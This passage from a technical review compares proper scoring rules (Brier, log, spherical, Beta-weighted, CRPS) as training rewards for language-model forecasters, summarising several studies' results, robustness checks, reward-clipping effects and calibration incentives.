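Beta(1,1) has a constant weight and gives half the Brier score. The log and spherical scores have the same form, but the log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)) and the spherical score's weight is highest at 0.5. On average, the extra penalty for a forecast that differs from the true probability depends only on the weight between the two. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) puts 97% of its weight between 0.25 and 0.75. If the true probability is 5%, the average extra penalty for a forecast of 15% is about a hundredth as large under Beta(8,8) as under Beta(1,1).

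The next table shows the results. The model answered each test question five times. Ranking ability is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that did not.

| Reward | Weight at 5% relative to 50% | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
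| Log | 5.3 | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training clearly helped under every rule. For example, the 95% interval for the improvement from Brier training runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The differences between the rules were much smaller, except that Beta(8,8) did worse, plausibly because it puts little weight on small probabilities and most of these events did not happen. The two rules with the most weight on small probabilities, log and Beta(2,8), had the lowest calibration error.

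Training on the evaluation score gave the best result for only two of the five scoring rules. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, and the log-trained model had the best log score. On the spherical score, the Brier-trained and log-trained models both beat the spherical-trained one. The log-trained model was also best on the Beta(2,8) score. The Beta(8,8)-trained model came last of the five on the Beta(8,8) score, with 0.1113 compared with 0.1078 for the Brier-trained model. If a reward gives little signal on most questions, training may never get near the theoretical optimum.

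### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in forecasts that is related to the outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation. The split relies on a statistical model of the forecasts, so the parts add up to an estimated improvement that differs from the observed one by one or two percentage points. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative figure means that the model got worse on that part.

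| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The Brier-trained and log-trained models improved by almost the same amount overall, but the Brier-trained model's forecasts carried more information and the log-trained model's were less noisy. This difference matters to someone who can ask the model several times, because combining answers cancels noise but cannot add information. Taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the log-trained one. After this step, the Brier-trained model also had the better log score.

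Under every rule, more than half of the estimated improvement came from lower bias. A correction that needs much less computation, such as shifting all of the untrained model's forecasts downwards, might achieve some of the same improvement. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a comparison of proper-score training with a separate calibrator, using the same data, model and amount of computation. Turtel and colleagues did not make this comparison.

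### Does the result hold up?

The comparison of five rules used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds, the Brier-trained model's small advantage in Brier score disappeared.

| | Log reward, mean | Log reward, range | Brier reward, mean | Brier reward, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1651 | 0.1638–0.1670 | 0.1662 | 0.1635–0.1682 |
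| Log score | 0.513 | 0.510–0.518 | 0.524 | 0.520–0.527 |
| Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.031–0.063 | 0.066 | 0.059–0.073 |
| Ranking ability | 0.740 | 0.735–0.743 | 0.740 | 0.733–0.752 |

Log training now has the better average on both scores. On the Brier score, runs trained with the same reward differ from each other by more than the two averages do, so the results don't show that either rule is better. The advantage in ranking ability has also disappeared. The matched reward kept its advantage only on the log score, where every log-trained run beat every Brier-trained run. Even that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the rules were equivalent.

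The error profiles still differed across the three seeds. Brier training again gave more information (by 2.5% of the Brier score) but also more noise (2.3%) and more bias (1.2%). The estimated probability that each difference is real exceeds 99.9%. This is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that information, noise and bias are the same in all three runs with the same reward, and so ignores differences between runs.

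Other features of the experiment limit what one can conclude about the rules themselves:

- The runs did not use the same amount of computation. Answers averaged 363 tokens (word fragments) under the spherical reward and 2,692 under Beta(8,8), and the Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one.
- All five rewards shared one learning rate and other settings, which Turtel and colleagues did not tune for each rule. A rule may have done badly because the settings suited it badly.
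- They clipped every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999. This caps the log penalty at 6.9, and so removes the very large penalties that most distinguish the log score from the others.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers forecasting models and tools, and the questions came from the company's software. The company has an interest in showing that such training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule does best.

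### Brier and log rewards in a second experiment

Ye and colleagues compared the same two rewards on a harder task. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, runs its own searches of a dated news archive before answering, and most of its questions have several possible outcomes. They trained the model with each reward, with and without rescaling, and tested each version on 3,188 forecasts after 39 training steps. The Brier scores here are on Brier's original scale, where 2 is the worst.

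| Reward | Rescaled | Brier score | Log score | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

Rescaling raised the Brier score by about 0.09 under both rewards and left the model worse than before training (0.731). Invalid answers, which receive the worst possible score, account for roughly half of that increase in the Brier runs but none of it in the log runs. Without rescaling, using the log reward instead of the Brier reward raised the Brier score by only 0.014.

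This time the Brier-trained model did better on both scores, the reverse of the three-seed averages in the other study. The gap is small, and the log-trained model's ten additional invalid answers explain about a third of it on the Brier score and more than half on the log score. The two experiments give no good reason to prefer either reward for accuracy, and how developers process the reward matters far more than which one they choose.

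Ye and colleagues also point out that a common safeguard makes the log score improper. To avoid infinite penalties, they raised the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.001 whenever it was lower. A forecaster who says 0 instead of 0.001 then gets the same penalty if the event happens and a slightly better score if it does not. For a yes-or-no event, the best forecast is 0 whenever the true probability is below about 0.27%. Clipping the whole forecast, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this incentive, although all forecasts below 0.1% then get the same score.

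### Rewards for being right

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is not a proper score. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and the likelier one is right 70% of the time. Choosing it with probability 0.7 earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while always choosing it earns 0.7, so training drives the model's probabilities to 0 and 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a correction for models whose option probabilities are available. If the probability the model gave the sampled option is subtracted from the reward of 1 or 0, the average update is exactly half the gradient that lowers the Brier score.

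When a model writes both an answer and its confidence in that answer, an accuracy reward does not encourage honest confidence because it scores only the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier reward for the confidence to the accuracy reward. Compared with the accuracy reward alone, this reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

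They prove that the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states a confidence equal to its probability of being right. The log score would not guarantee this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward with the Brier score is p², which rises with p. With the log score it is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A model would then do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a reward of 0. The log score can still work as the reward when the question is fixed and the model chooses only the probability, as in the event forecasts above.

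The same study partly addresses the survey's call for a separate calibrator. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to judge the answers of the accuracy-trained one. Its Brier score was 0.22 on the original kind of question, almost as good as the 0.21 from the combined reward. On six data sets of unfamiliar questions, the combined reward still scored 0.21, but the second model did worse, scoring 0.27 when trained on the log score and 0.32 when trained on the Brier score itself.

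In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the combined reward to open-ended forecasts, such as who will become prime minister. Their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. By the formula above, a guess with a 5% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown". Adding a further point for a correct answer raises this average to 0.0525, which strengthens the incentive to guess without changing the optimum. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier score on their 207 validation questions.

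### Numbers written as digits

When a forecast is a number, the CRPS is again an option. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, compare it with likelihood for a language model that writes numbers digit by digit. They read the probability of each possible digit from the model, so they can differentiate either score and don't need reinforcement learning.

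For likelihood, the loss is the sum of the log scores of the correct digits. The CRPS requires cumulative probabilities, which Yan and colleagues compute without adding up thousands of numbers by following the digits of the threshold. A three-digit number is below 237 if its first digit is 0 or 1, if it starts with 2 and the second digit is below 3, or if it starts with 23 and the third digit is below 7. One pass of the model along the digits 2, 3, 7 gives all the probabilities needed for these cases. On their grid of 10,000 values, the CRPS is a sum over 9,999 thresholds, so they sample two thresholds for each training case and weight them to make the gradient correct on average.

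They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 simulated outcomes from a known two-peaked distribution, three times with each loss. They always kept the version with the best CRPS on validation data, which, if anything, favours CRPS training. The threshold log score in the table replaces the CRPS's squared difference at each threshold with a log score.

| Training loss | CRPS | Squared error of the cumulative distribution | Log score |
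|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.2165 | 0.0034 | 7.84 |
| CRPS | 0.2197 | 0.0058 | 8.16 |
| Threshold log score | 0.2219 | 0.0069 | 8.18 |

Likelihood training did 1.5% better than CRPS training even on the CRPS itself. That figure understates the difference, because even the true distribution would have a CRPS of about 0.213. The middle column shows the excess over that minimum, which was 70% larger after CRPS training than after likelihood training.

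The result agrees with the theory that likelihood uses the data most efficiently when the model is correct, since digit probabilities can represent almost any distribution. But the CRPS loss also samples only two of 9,999 thresholds, which adds noise that the likelihood loss does not have. The likelihood runs reached their best validation score after about 800 updates, while the CRPS runs took about 2,000 of the 2,250 allowed. Using more thresholds per case might narrow the gap but would require more computation.

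Training by likelihood also works when some outcomes are censored, as in the survival studies described earlier. Yan and colleagues trained the same model to predict how long computer programs take to run, after cutting off 45% of the training runs at a time limit. Training with the likelihood for censored data gave a CRPS 6.8% lower than training only on the completed runs. Treating the unfinished runs as if they had ended just after the limit was worse than discarding them, with a CRPS 15% higher.
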